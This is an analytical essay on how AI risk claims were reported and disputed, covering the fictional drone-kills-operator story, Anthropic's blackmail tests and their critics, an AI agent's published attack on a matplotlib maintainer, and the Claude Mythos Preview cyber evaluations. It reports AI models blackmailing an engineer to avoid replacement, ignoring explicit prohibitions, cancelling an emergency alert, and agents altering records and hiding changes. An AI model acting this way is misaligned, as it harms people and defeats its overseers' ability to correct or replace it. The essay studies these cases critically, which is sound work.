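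This match with theory should have counted for less than it did. A real test of a flawed scoring system might produce such a result, but anyone who knew the theory could also have made it up. Specific details would have helped readers tell which had happened, but the story had hardly any. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn’t* pointed out that nobody had said what kind of simulation it was or which AI program had gone wrong.

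The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* had raised better questions in its first report, before the denial. It asked how a drone that needed human approval to strike could strike without it, and why the designers had only deducted points for attacks on their own side when they could have blocked such attacks altogether. The first question exposes a gap in the story, because killing the operator would help the drone only if it were allowed to fire when nobody answered.

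The timing also helped the story spread, because the heads of the main AI companies had signed the statement on extinction only days earlier. Scharre thought that a year before, the story might have interested only a few people who follow military AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, said the story confirmed the worst fears of people who didn't trust the military with AI, and that the retraction made no difference to them.

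### Was a test unnecessary?

Hamilton withdrew his claim that the event had happened. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment but would not "need to in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

This argument has some merit. A designer can work through the arithmetic above without a simulator and will write a better scoring rule as a result. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, argued that the episode should increase confidence in the department because it showed people thinking about safety problems before running a simulation, let alone fighting a battle. Scharre also called it a good thought experiment, since systems sometimes do surprising things and the military should try to anticipate them.

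But a drone wouldn't necessarily find the behaviour that the arithmetic shows would score best. A learning program has to find a strategy by chance during training or understand its situation well enough to plan one. Planning this one would require it to connect a person, a tower and the orders it receives. Scharre said that surprising behaviour in such programs rarely comes from a higher-level understanding that leads them to turn on a controller. More often they take an instruction literally or find a loophole in the scoring, as the Tetris player did. Shanahan said he did not think the events could have happened as Hamilton described them.

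A test could have shown how often a drone of that kind attacks its operator and whether a small change to the scoring stops it. Calling the outcome "plausible" answers neither question. The society's notice also used the phrase "likely outcomes", a stronger claim for which Hamilton offered no evidence.

Jabberwocking's blog post *When AI goes rogue* raised a different objection. It noted that in Hamilton's first account, the Air Force was training an AI and running a simulation, with unexpected results. In the corrected account, there was no training or simulation, and the outcome was so obvious that there was hardly any point in running one. dot.LA wrote more bluntly that the new statement sounded a lot like "I made it all up."

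The blog's objection is strong. Robinson and Bridgewater had introduced the story as an example of AI finding "highly unexpected" ways to reach its goal. A thought experiment contains only what its author thought of, so it can illustrate a warning about such behavior but cannot provide an example or evidence of it.

### Who made the error

Hamilton deserves most of the blame. Stefanek's claim that Hamilton's comments were taken out of context is hard to accept, because Robinson and Bridgewater quoted several sentences from him and included the moral he drew. Hamilton described training and a simulation, and he later said he had misspoken.

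The two editors added a Skynet heading and repeated the phrase "simulated test" in their own text, without saying when or where anyone had run it. News outlets then published the claim before the Air Force responded. The Air Force later told DefenseScoop that it had clarified matters after "inaccurate reporting", but the reports were inaccurate mainly because reporters had believed an officer's account of his own service's work.

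No AI company or safety research group was involved. Hamilton's job was to test AI, and Shanahan described him as deeply involved in the Air Force's work on responsible AI, so someone professionally concerned with safety did tell a false story. But he told it in a talk, with no paper or data to support it, and no published research depended on it.

### Who has used the story since

Some people kept repeating the story as true. On 2 June an Instagram account posted a video in which the YouTuber Philip DeFranco presented the simulation as real. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed...*, could not establish when DeFranco recorded it, so it may predate the correction. Das (2023), in *Rogue Weapon*, reported on the Indian site Firstpost that a drone had gone "berserk". The article is timed at 3:08 pm in India on 2 June, more than four hours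 after Vice reported the denial, if Vice's times are New York times. Firstpost's headline was still in place in 2025 or later.

Others knew about the denial and doubted it. The War Zone questioned whether a press office at headquarters would know about an obscure test at a base in Florida, which was reasonable until Hamilton withdrew the story. Gizmodo raised the possibility of a cover-up but admitted that it had no evidence of one. A passage in Improve the News' *US Military Denies AI-Controlled Drone Killed Its Operator* claimed that a very similar attack "did happen", and cited "another report" from the same conference about a drone that attacked a tower. The tower attack was the second half of Hamilton's story, but the passage presented it as a separate incident.

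Critics of AI panic took up the story just as fast. The day after the news broke, Gizmodo wrote that the episode summed up a confused public conversation in which most people could not tell fantasy and public relations from real technology. dot.LA used it to criticize journalists, for whom "AI doomerism" had become a new beat. On 8 June, Knight (2023) asked in a Wired newsletter, *The Military AI That Went Rogue (Only It Didn't)*, whether such science-fiction speculation was itself a kind of safety risk. These writers used the story fairly, since it is good evidence of how easily the press and its readers accepted a frightening claim about AI.

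Kaushik and Korda (2023) opened their July essay on AI policy, *Panic about overhyped AI risk could lead to the wrong kind of regulation*, with the drone story and complained of a "calorie-free media panic". They did not dismiss AI risk, however. One of them had tricked ChatGPT into explaining how to build explosives and adapt them into a dirty bomb, and they wanted careful regulation rather than simplistic rules.

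Cory Doctorow used the story as an example of criti-hype. In Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, he joked that any general would want a drone smart enough to work out that it should attack its own control tower. He was right that the story flattered the technology, but "criti-hype" fits less well if it implies a sales pitch, because Hamilton was not selling anything.

The dated examples all come from the summer of 2023, and none of these critics has the political reach of Palihapitiya, who was still citing GPT-2 seven years after its release. The examples are too few to show how often people have used the drone story since, but they give no reason to call it a standard example in arguments against AI warnings. GPT-2 suits that purpose better than a colonel's slip at a conference, because two of the people who announced it later helped found Anthropic, and critics can hold the old warning against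 a company that is issuing new ones.

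## The Claude blackmail test of 2025

Two years after Colonel Hamilton described a drone test that never happened, Anthropic ran a test with a similar plot, and it has never retracted the result. Claude played an assistant at an invented company and threatened to reveal a man's affair unless he stopped another AI system from replacing Claude.

Some critics write as if somebody had exposed it anyway. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), a review of a documentary, lists the story among the film's falsehoods and calls it already "debunked". In the film, the director asks if it's true that nobody taught Claude to blackmail people, and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research answers that "it learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt objects that Anthropic's researchers had first put the model under strong pressure and worked through hundreds of prompts. This is a fair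 criticism of Ladish, who made the behaviour sound spontaneous, but not of Anthropic, which had described the pressure from the start.

### What Anthropic tested

The story first appeared in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic gave the model emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison. Claude attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described the replacement as more capable but with the same values, and more often when they implied that the replacement had different values.

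Anthropic openly stated in the system card that "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* quotes this sentence.

A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several developers. In the first demonstration, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, operated a computer desktop as "Alex", the email agent of a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Its instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. It read that Kyle Johnson, the new technology chief, would shut it down at five o'clock in favour of a system with a more global outlook, and then found emails about Johnson's affair. It listed five options, including doing nothing and asking Johnson to talk, and chose to send him a message that hinted at what it knew and gave him seven minutes.

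Running the test on a simulated desktop was slow, so for the main comparison the researchers supplied the emails as plain text and ran the same prompt 100 times on each model.

| Share of runs with blackmail | Models |
|---|---|
| 95–96% | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 79–87% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta, DeepSeek-R1 |
| 51–67% | GPT-4.5 Preview, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 3 |
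| 9–15% | GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5, Qwen3-235B |
| 0% | Llama 4 Maverick |

These rates come from the condition with the most pressure, where the model both faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. The researchers then removed one source of pressure at a time. Some models still behaved harmfully when they faced replacement by a better-performing model with no conflict over goals, or when their goals conflicted with the company's but the emails clearly promised that nobody would replace them. No model misbehaved when both pressures were removed.

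The researchers also ruled out harmless alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who might take over Johnson's job agreed with him. Anthropic explained that this limited any misbehaviour to one category, which made models easier to compare. It also made the test less realistic. Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers' warning that real deployments usually offer "much more nuanced alternatives", so a model might find another path. The researchers also wrote that their exact scenarios were unlikely to occur, and that they knew of no such case outside the laboratory.

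Anthropic left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because they often misunderstood the scenario, according to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*.

### The headlines

Most of the coverage mentioned the test conditions, but usually below a headline that left them out. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure in its headline, then explained in the article that the number needed context. Fortune's May summary was better because it put "in a fictional test" in its first sentence.

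Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, wrongly claimed in eWeek that "every single major AI model they tested did the same thing". Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone in the main test, and three other models rarely did. Llama's blackmail rate did reach 12% after the researchers made a small addition to the prompt, so Harvey could have written that nearly any model might blackmail someone under some version of the test. Anthropic itself made a similar claim, that models from every developer had misbehaved "in at least some cases".

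Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie* led with the most extreme scenario, in which the model could leave an executive to die by canceling an emergency alert. Most of the models were willing to do it. The headline suggests a person being rude to a chatbot, but the experiment gave an AI agent control over a rescue. Anthropic itself called this scenario more artificial than the others.

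The percentages have caused a subtler mistake. Thubron (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, wrote that Claude had resorted to blackmail "in up to 96% of scenarios", but the figure is 96 out of 100 runs of a single scenario. A language model's output varies from run to run, so repeating a prompt measures how often that prompt produces blackmail, not what share of situations would.

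Critics blamed Anthropic for the coverage, as they had blamed OpenAI in 2019. According to *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, wrote that the company was getting exactly the breathless attention it had hoped for. He had no evidence of what Anthropic had hoped for, but some emerged later. In a remark that Willison (2026) reposted, a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the test had been "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make the risk feel real.

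This is stronger evidence of motive than critics had in the GPT-2 dispute, because it comes from inside the company. It doesn't affect the numbers, which others could check because Anthropic published its code. But it makes Anthropic partly responsible for the headlines, since the team chose the scenario for its shock value and should have expected newspapers to repeat the shocking part.

### David Sacks's case against the study

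Sacks made his case on Fox Business in April 2026. Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, had claimed that every model in the study "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". That was an exaggeration, and Sacks had reason to correct it, because the researchers had given the models access to the email in the blackmail scenario.

Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes an expert who said that the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a headline-grabbing result. He added that blackmail was the only logical outcome of their setup and that a year later nobody had seen the behaviour "in the wild".

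Fox Business gives no source for the figure of 200. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the day the June study came out, mentions "hundreds of iterations". Weiss-Blatt, writing shortly before Sacks spoke, says Anthropic's researchers admitted to "hundreds of prompts". Sacks's number is probably a version of the same admission, but neither earlier account gives an exact count or specifies whether the hundreds refer to the May test, the June test or both.

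In all these accounts, the number refers to drafts of the prompt, the text that sets up the scenario. With the finished prompt, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail almost every time, so "over 200 times" does not mean one success in 200 attempts, though it is easily misread that way.

Redrafting a prompt that many times does create a selection effect, but selection can't explain why the chosen prompt keeps producing the same result. Publishing the most dramatic of 200 scenarios shows little about the other 199, and even less about how a model would behave in an ordinary office. But if the chosen prompt produced blackmail only once in a hundred runs, another hundred runs would yield about one more case, and Anthropic got 96. Models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek also produced blackmail at high rates. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* makes this argument too, although it wrongly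 puts every model's rate above 80%, when only five of the 16 were that high.

Sacks's claim that blackmail was the only logical result is weaker. The researchers designed the scenario so that only blackmail would save the model's goal, but a model could still let the goal fail, and some did. Given the same prompt, GPT-4o did not resort to blackmail in 85 of 100 runs. In some of those runs it may have misunderstood the situation, but the results show that the prompt did not force blackmail. Blackmail is the only logical result only if a model will do anything to reach its goal, which is what the experiment was testing.

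He also said that the AI was following instructions. The instruction to consider its long-term goals did push Claude toward blackmail, as did the order to serve American interests in the main test. But nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and when the researchers explicitly prohibited such behaviour, the models often disobeyed. Live Science reported that written rules against endangering people reduced blackmail and espionage but did not end them. A model that breaks a direct prohibition to serve a vaguer goal is following only some of its instructions, which anyone deploying it would want to know.

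### What a constructed test can show

Defenders of such experiments usually say that they show what a model can do, not how often it will do it. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that a strange scenario is still informative because it shows that a behaviour exists and which conditions bring it out. On this view, critics who call the test unrealistic are faulting it for not measuring how often the behaviour will occur, which it was not designed to do.

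"Can" understates the result, however. Any model that writes fluent emails can write a threatening one on request. In the experiment, models produced threats nobody had asked for, after their developers had trained them to avoid harming people. Anthropic concluded that current safety training did not reliably prevent this. A single scenario is enough to support that conclusion, much as a single input that crashes a program is enough to prove it has a bug, but measuring how often the behavior affects users takes a different kind of study.

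The LessWrong post also suggests measuring how long it takes people to make a model misbehave, as a rough guide to how likely the behaviour is in practice. By that standard, the number of drafts is a useful result. If the researchers did need 200, blackmail was hard to produce in 2025, and Anthropic's defenders should want that figure in the headline as much as Sacks does.

### Lessons from a chimp

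The most careful criticism came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and her trainers were thrilled when she signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia, recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and funding for the field collapsed.

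Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having weak theory, and describing results in exaggerated language. Their example of an anecdote is the story that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

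The blackmail study does fairly well on the first two complaints, because it reported rates for 16 models and had a control condition in which nothing went wrong. But that control removed only the model's motive and kept the rest of the contrived scenario. Summerfield and colleagues point out that nobody could tell whether the same thing would have happened in a more natural scenario, so the study revealed little about how likely the models are to blackmail people in the real world. They also note that Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the story ruled out other solutions and pushed the model towards blackmail.

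They suggest that much of the alarm comes from the story in which a test is set. If a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody treats that as an extinction risk. Yet when researchers find similar wavering over an order to shut down, they describe it as resistance. This argument works well against some of the shutdown experiments, but less well against the blackmail test, where the models chose a harmful method that neither of their instructions had mentioned.

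Their complaint about language is harder to answer. Anthropic wrote that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without revealing how he behaves at home. Anthropic had one piece of evidence against this comparison. It asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test, and Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. That is suggestive, but a character in a play also treats the events around him as real, so Claude's statement may have been part of the performance.

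The comparison with an actor also has a practical limit. Unlike an actor holding a fake gun, a model playing a villain with access to a working email account would send a real threat. Summerfield and colleagues write that they want better methods because they take such risks seriously, so their paper is a poor source for anyone who wants to call the experiment a hoax.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

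When Sacks said nobody had seen the behaviour in the wild, he was repeating a limitation Anthropic had stated in its study. An incident in February 2026, two months before he spoke, comes closest to contradicting him.

Matplotlib is a free program for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project required a human contributor who could show they understood the changes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent then published a long attack on Shambaugh and later posted an apology. The attack accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, belittled his work and attributed his decision to ego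 and fear of competition. Shambaugh called the episode a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild".

Whether he was right depends on how much the agent did by itself. Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human?* (2026) asked whether a person had set up the agent's account, prompted it to submit the code or told it to react angrily to a rejection. These questions matter because if the owner ordered the attack, a person used software to harass a volunteer, and the case has no bearing on Anthropic's experiment. Tom's Hardware largely follows Shambaugh's account and does not identify the owner, so its article can't settle the matter.

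The rest of the critique is less careful. The Internet Governance Project suspected that the incident might be a laboratory experiment and asked what Shambaugh's connection to Anthropic was, apparently because the Wall Street Journal had illustrated its report with a picture of Dario Amodei. It offered no evidence of a connection. Its general rule is that signs of machine autonomy vanish once researchers disclose how they set up a test. That describes part of what happened with the blackmail study, but it can't be assumed in advance for an event on a public website.

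Ars Technica retracted an article about the incident because it contained fabricated quotations. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's story took the retraction as a sign that the story was fake. Another reader replied that the retraction concerned the quotations and that the underlying events had still happened.

Even if MJ Rathbun acted alone, it did not commit blackmail. It had no secret to reveal, and it published its attack without first offering Shambaugh a way to prevent it. Sacks's claim therefore survives if he meant blackmail specifically. It looks shakier if he meant that agents don't turn on people who block their goals. (In July, three months after he spoke, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was also not blackmail.)

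The absence of known blackmail cases is weak evidence. Anthropic noted in 2025 that most people still used AI only through chat, where a model can't search a mailbox or send a threat. Blackmail victims also have a reason to keep quiet. And by the time Sacks spoke, Anthropic had spent months training its models not to blackmail anyone.

### Anthropic's explanation

In May 2026 Anthropic published its explanation of the behaviour. It summarised the explanation on X, saying Claude had learned from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival. Thubron called this an excuse and joked, "so it's our fault".

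The full version assigns more of the blame to Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. Anthropic's training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from training in other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. They attributed the behaviour mainly to the gap. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary chats, with hardly any examples in which the model could use tools such as email. They believe that Claude, in an unfamiliar situation, fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as such stories usually go.

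They had some evidence for this. In a related test about sabotaging medical research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The AI in the blackmail study was called Alex. Training a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail.

The second finding shows that good stories help, but it doesn't show that bad ones caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" picked up its expectations from science fiction. Elon Musk joked, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, and then added "Maybe me too". The joke implies that people who warn about dangerous AI have helped to create it. The experiments can't support that accusation, because they don't separate warnings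 like Yudkowsky's from films and novels.

The explanation partly supports Sacks's view. If Claude was continuing a story, "scheming" is a misleading word for what it did, and the actor comparison from *Lessons from a Chimp* looks apt. But the gap in the training was real, and it would have affected any Claude 4 model that a company connected to its email, whether or not anyone was running a test. The Next Web (2026) similarly wrote that the harm is the same if the AI was only playing a part.

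The Next Web also reported Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. Haiku 4.5's score deserves some suspicion because Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, which they warn can remove a symptom while leaving the underlying problem. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

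Training on imitation alone had a limited effect. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests of this type, and 15% of the time after training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient method was training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. It matched the best results from the imitation method with 1/28 as much text, and the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations because those conversations are so unlike the test.

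Anthropic did not train its later models on copies of the test, which makes their scores of zero more convincing. However, their training data may have included news coverage of the test, and a model that recognises the scenario may behave well for that reason. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately used models whose original training ended before the blackmail study appeared, whereas a year of coverage has been available for training newer models.

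A model that scores zero on this test may also still engage in other kinds of misconduct. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported that AI agents in other simulated workplaces altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.

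## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and the comparison with GPT-2

The public first heard of Claude Mythos because of a mistake at Anthropic. In March 2026 Fortune reported that the company was testing the model and that the model posed security risks. Shares in cybersecurity firms fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the leak of a company blog post to human error and a badly configured publishing system. In the post, Anthropic predicted a wave of models that could exploit software flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic had presumably written the post for publication, so the leak does not prove that the warning was sincere, but the company did not choose when the alarm began.

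Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. It claimed that AI could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and some of them might not be careful. It warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

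Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public and gave access to organisations that could use it for defence. It named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

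Much of the press wrote that Anthropic had called Mythos "too dangerous to release". As in 2019, the phrase does not appear in the announcement, but the paraphrase is fairer this time. OpenAI had said it was unsure about withholding GPT-2, while Anthropic expressed no such doubt when it said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely.

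### The evidence Anthropic published

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for security flaws. The company put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet, asked Mythos to find a security problem, and left it to read the code and experiment. It ran many copies at once, each concentrating on a different file, and a final copy read the reports and filtered out the trivial ones. Nearly all the flaws came from runs in which nobody helped the model after the first request.

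The biggest change was in the model's ability to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried several hundred times to write exploits for flaws it had found in part of the Firefox browser and succeeded twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment, Mythos succeeded 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took full control of ten fully updated targets, while the older models took full control of none.

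Anthropic's three showcase examples vary in seriousness. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let a stranger crash any machine running it. Another was a chain of flaws in Linux that would give complete control of a machine to an attacker who already had ordinary user access. The third was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The All-In podcast repeated the FFmpeg example, but Carlini and colleagues wrote that the flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack.

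They also explained that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and that nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. Retelling this as a $50 hack leaves out the cost of the other runs.

The claim about "thousands" of serious flaws has less evidence behind it. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and Anthropic would not describe the rest in case attackers used them. Security contractors hired by Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if the unchecked reports were as good, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more in the next category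 down. That assumption is uncertain because Anthropic sends contractors the flaws that look most severe, so the 198 were probably not a typical sample.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders would find some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes for various undisclosed flaws and exploits. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one letter of the document would produce a different hash. Anthropic promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw, and anyone can then confirm that the text is the same as it was in April. People will still have to read the document to judge whether the flaw was serious.

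### The comparison with GPT-2

Palihapitiya drew the comparison in an episode of All-In recorded on 9 April and released the next day. The moderator, Jason Calacanis, asked him whether this was "the boy who cried wolf" or the real thing. Palihapitiya answered that it was mostly theatre. He said that in February 2019, when Amodei was still at OpenAI, "they did the same thing with GPT-2". By his account, people expected a flood of spam and misinformation, OpenAI released the model in steps over six or nine months, and in the end "it was a huge nothing burger", according to StationLM's transcript. The phrase referred to GPT-2, though it could easily be misquoted as describing Mythos.

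He was right about the size of GPT-2, the steps and the people. But he also said that GPT-2 was "supposed to be the end of days", which OpenAI never suggested. He used the same words for the alarm over Mythos, which was also inaccurate because Anthropic was warning about more frequent and more destructive cyberattacks.

His other arguments that day had nothing to do with 2019. He said that a very sophisticated hacker could probably do the same things with Opus, which customers could already use. He also said that if exploits were this easy to find, repairing everything would mean shutting down the internet for about five years, so giving large companies a few months' head start would achieve little. The Firefox experiment counts against the first claim when the models are compared on their own, though a skilled person might make up for what Opus lacked. Carlini and colleagues' figures give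 the second claim some support, because flaws were clearly being found faster than they were being repaired.

But neither argument shows that the warning was false. If the internet has more exploitable holes than anyone could repair in years, and good hackers can already find them with an ordinary commercial product, the danger is larger than Anthropic said. Palihapitiya was really attacking the remedy. He complained, for instance, that the partners did not include energy companies or airlines. Someone at the table replied that these might be customers of the partners, which is a fair answer for any that use Microsoft or Linux software.

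Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, made a more general case that month in an article that The Straits Times reprinted as *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch," she wrote. She cited research from the 1940s onward that found people trust an argument more when the speaker admits its weaknesses, and she thought AI companies were exploiting this by talking about their products' dangers. She wrote that OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 and "nothing happened beyond stirring greater intrigue into what OpenAI was building".

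People who cite Olson's column as a debunking of Mythos are claiming more than she did. Her theory explains why a company might gain from a warning, but the company would gain in the same way if the warning were true, and she seems to have seen this. She called Anthropic's evidence unsettling and conceded that, without any insight into the model, it was difficult to tell how far the company was scaremongering. She was much firmer about the industry's predictions of mass unemployment, which she countered with labour-market figures.

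Before Calacanis brought up the boy, David Sacks had asked whether Anthropic was "crying wolf", but he judged this warning "more on the real side". He expected software companies to have about six months to repair old flaws before everyone had access to such tools, because he thought Chinese open models were roughly that far behind. He did not think there would be a doomsday if companies used that time. He added that even if the whole thing were theatre, "we can't take the risk".

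Sacks's approach is better than Palihapitiya's. Sacks let Anthropic's record lower his trust in the company, then asked whether the claim made sense without that trust. His last remark is weaker, because it would apply to any warning about a large enough disaster.

The Economist cited the same history but sided with Anthropic. *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* (2026) recalls that OpenAI released GPT-2 within the year and that far more powerful models have followed "without unleashing Armageddon". But it allows that Amodei might be right this time, and the summary in Mint's reprint said his warnings "should not be dismissed". The Spectator Australia complained more bluntly of "the same sceptical reflex" that greets every new model. It also reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had told the big banks to strengthen their cyber defences. This shows that the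 government took the warning seriously, but Bessent may have known no more about the model than the banks did.

### How similar the two cases are

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Spam, impersonation, fake news | Break-ins, stolen data, crashed systems |
| Evidence at the announcement | A research paper and examples of the model's writing | Flaws in named programs, some already repaired, and Anthropic's own tests |
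| What the developer withheld | The full model, training data and training code, but not a small version | The whole model, except from selected organisations |
| Who could check early on | Journalists who tried the full model, and anyone who wanted the small one | Over 50 organisations, the maintainers of the affected software, and a British government institute |
| Commercial interest | A non-profit laboratory with publicity to gain | A company with very large revenue, preparing to sell shares |

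The most important difference between the two cases is the kind of harm. GPT-2's propaganda could do harm only if it persuaded people. An exploit doesn't depend on persuasion, and a researcher can test whether it works by running it. A successful laboratory test is much closer to a disaster than a page of fluent text was to a swayed election, though a real attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid being caught.

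Defenders can also do more with a delay. Nine months was not enough to produce a reliable detector for GPT-2's text, but a software company that learns of a flaw can fix it, and the exploit then fails on every machine that installs the update. Palihapitiya is right that many machines won't get the update for a long time. Anthropic's rule that a person must check each report slows fixes further, though Carlini and colleagues wrote that they might eventually have to relax it. Even if defenders can't fix everything, the delay is worthwhile as long as they start with the worst flaws in the most widely used software.

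The critics have a much better case about money than they had in 2019. StationLM's summary of the episode puts Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $30 billion a year, and Olson mentioned the company's hopes of a stock-market listing. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The safety programme therefore also introduced Anthropic to some of the richest customers in the world. Brad Gerstner replied that Anthropic could have released the model at once to get further ahead of its competitors. He had money in the company, but his point is sound. Anthropic gave up some sales to the general public but gained attention and large clients, so it is hard for outsiders to know whether it made a sacrifice overall.

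Outside tests of Mythos took only weeks to appear, whereas the first figures on how readers judged GPT-2's writing took six months.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was a good choice to examine Mythos because its researchers had published the paper *Lessons from a Chimp*, which criticised Anthropic's blackmail experiment, among others. AISI reported its first results on Mythos in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

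Some of the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model had completed any of these before April 2025. AISI described this as continued improvement, not a sudden jump.

The more important test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so the test gave little evidence of what it could do with the machinery.

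Both simulations were easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone had already given it access and directed it to attack. AISI would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

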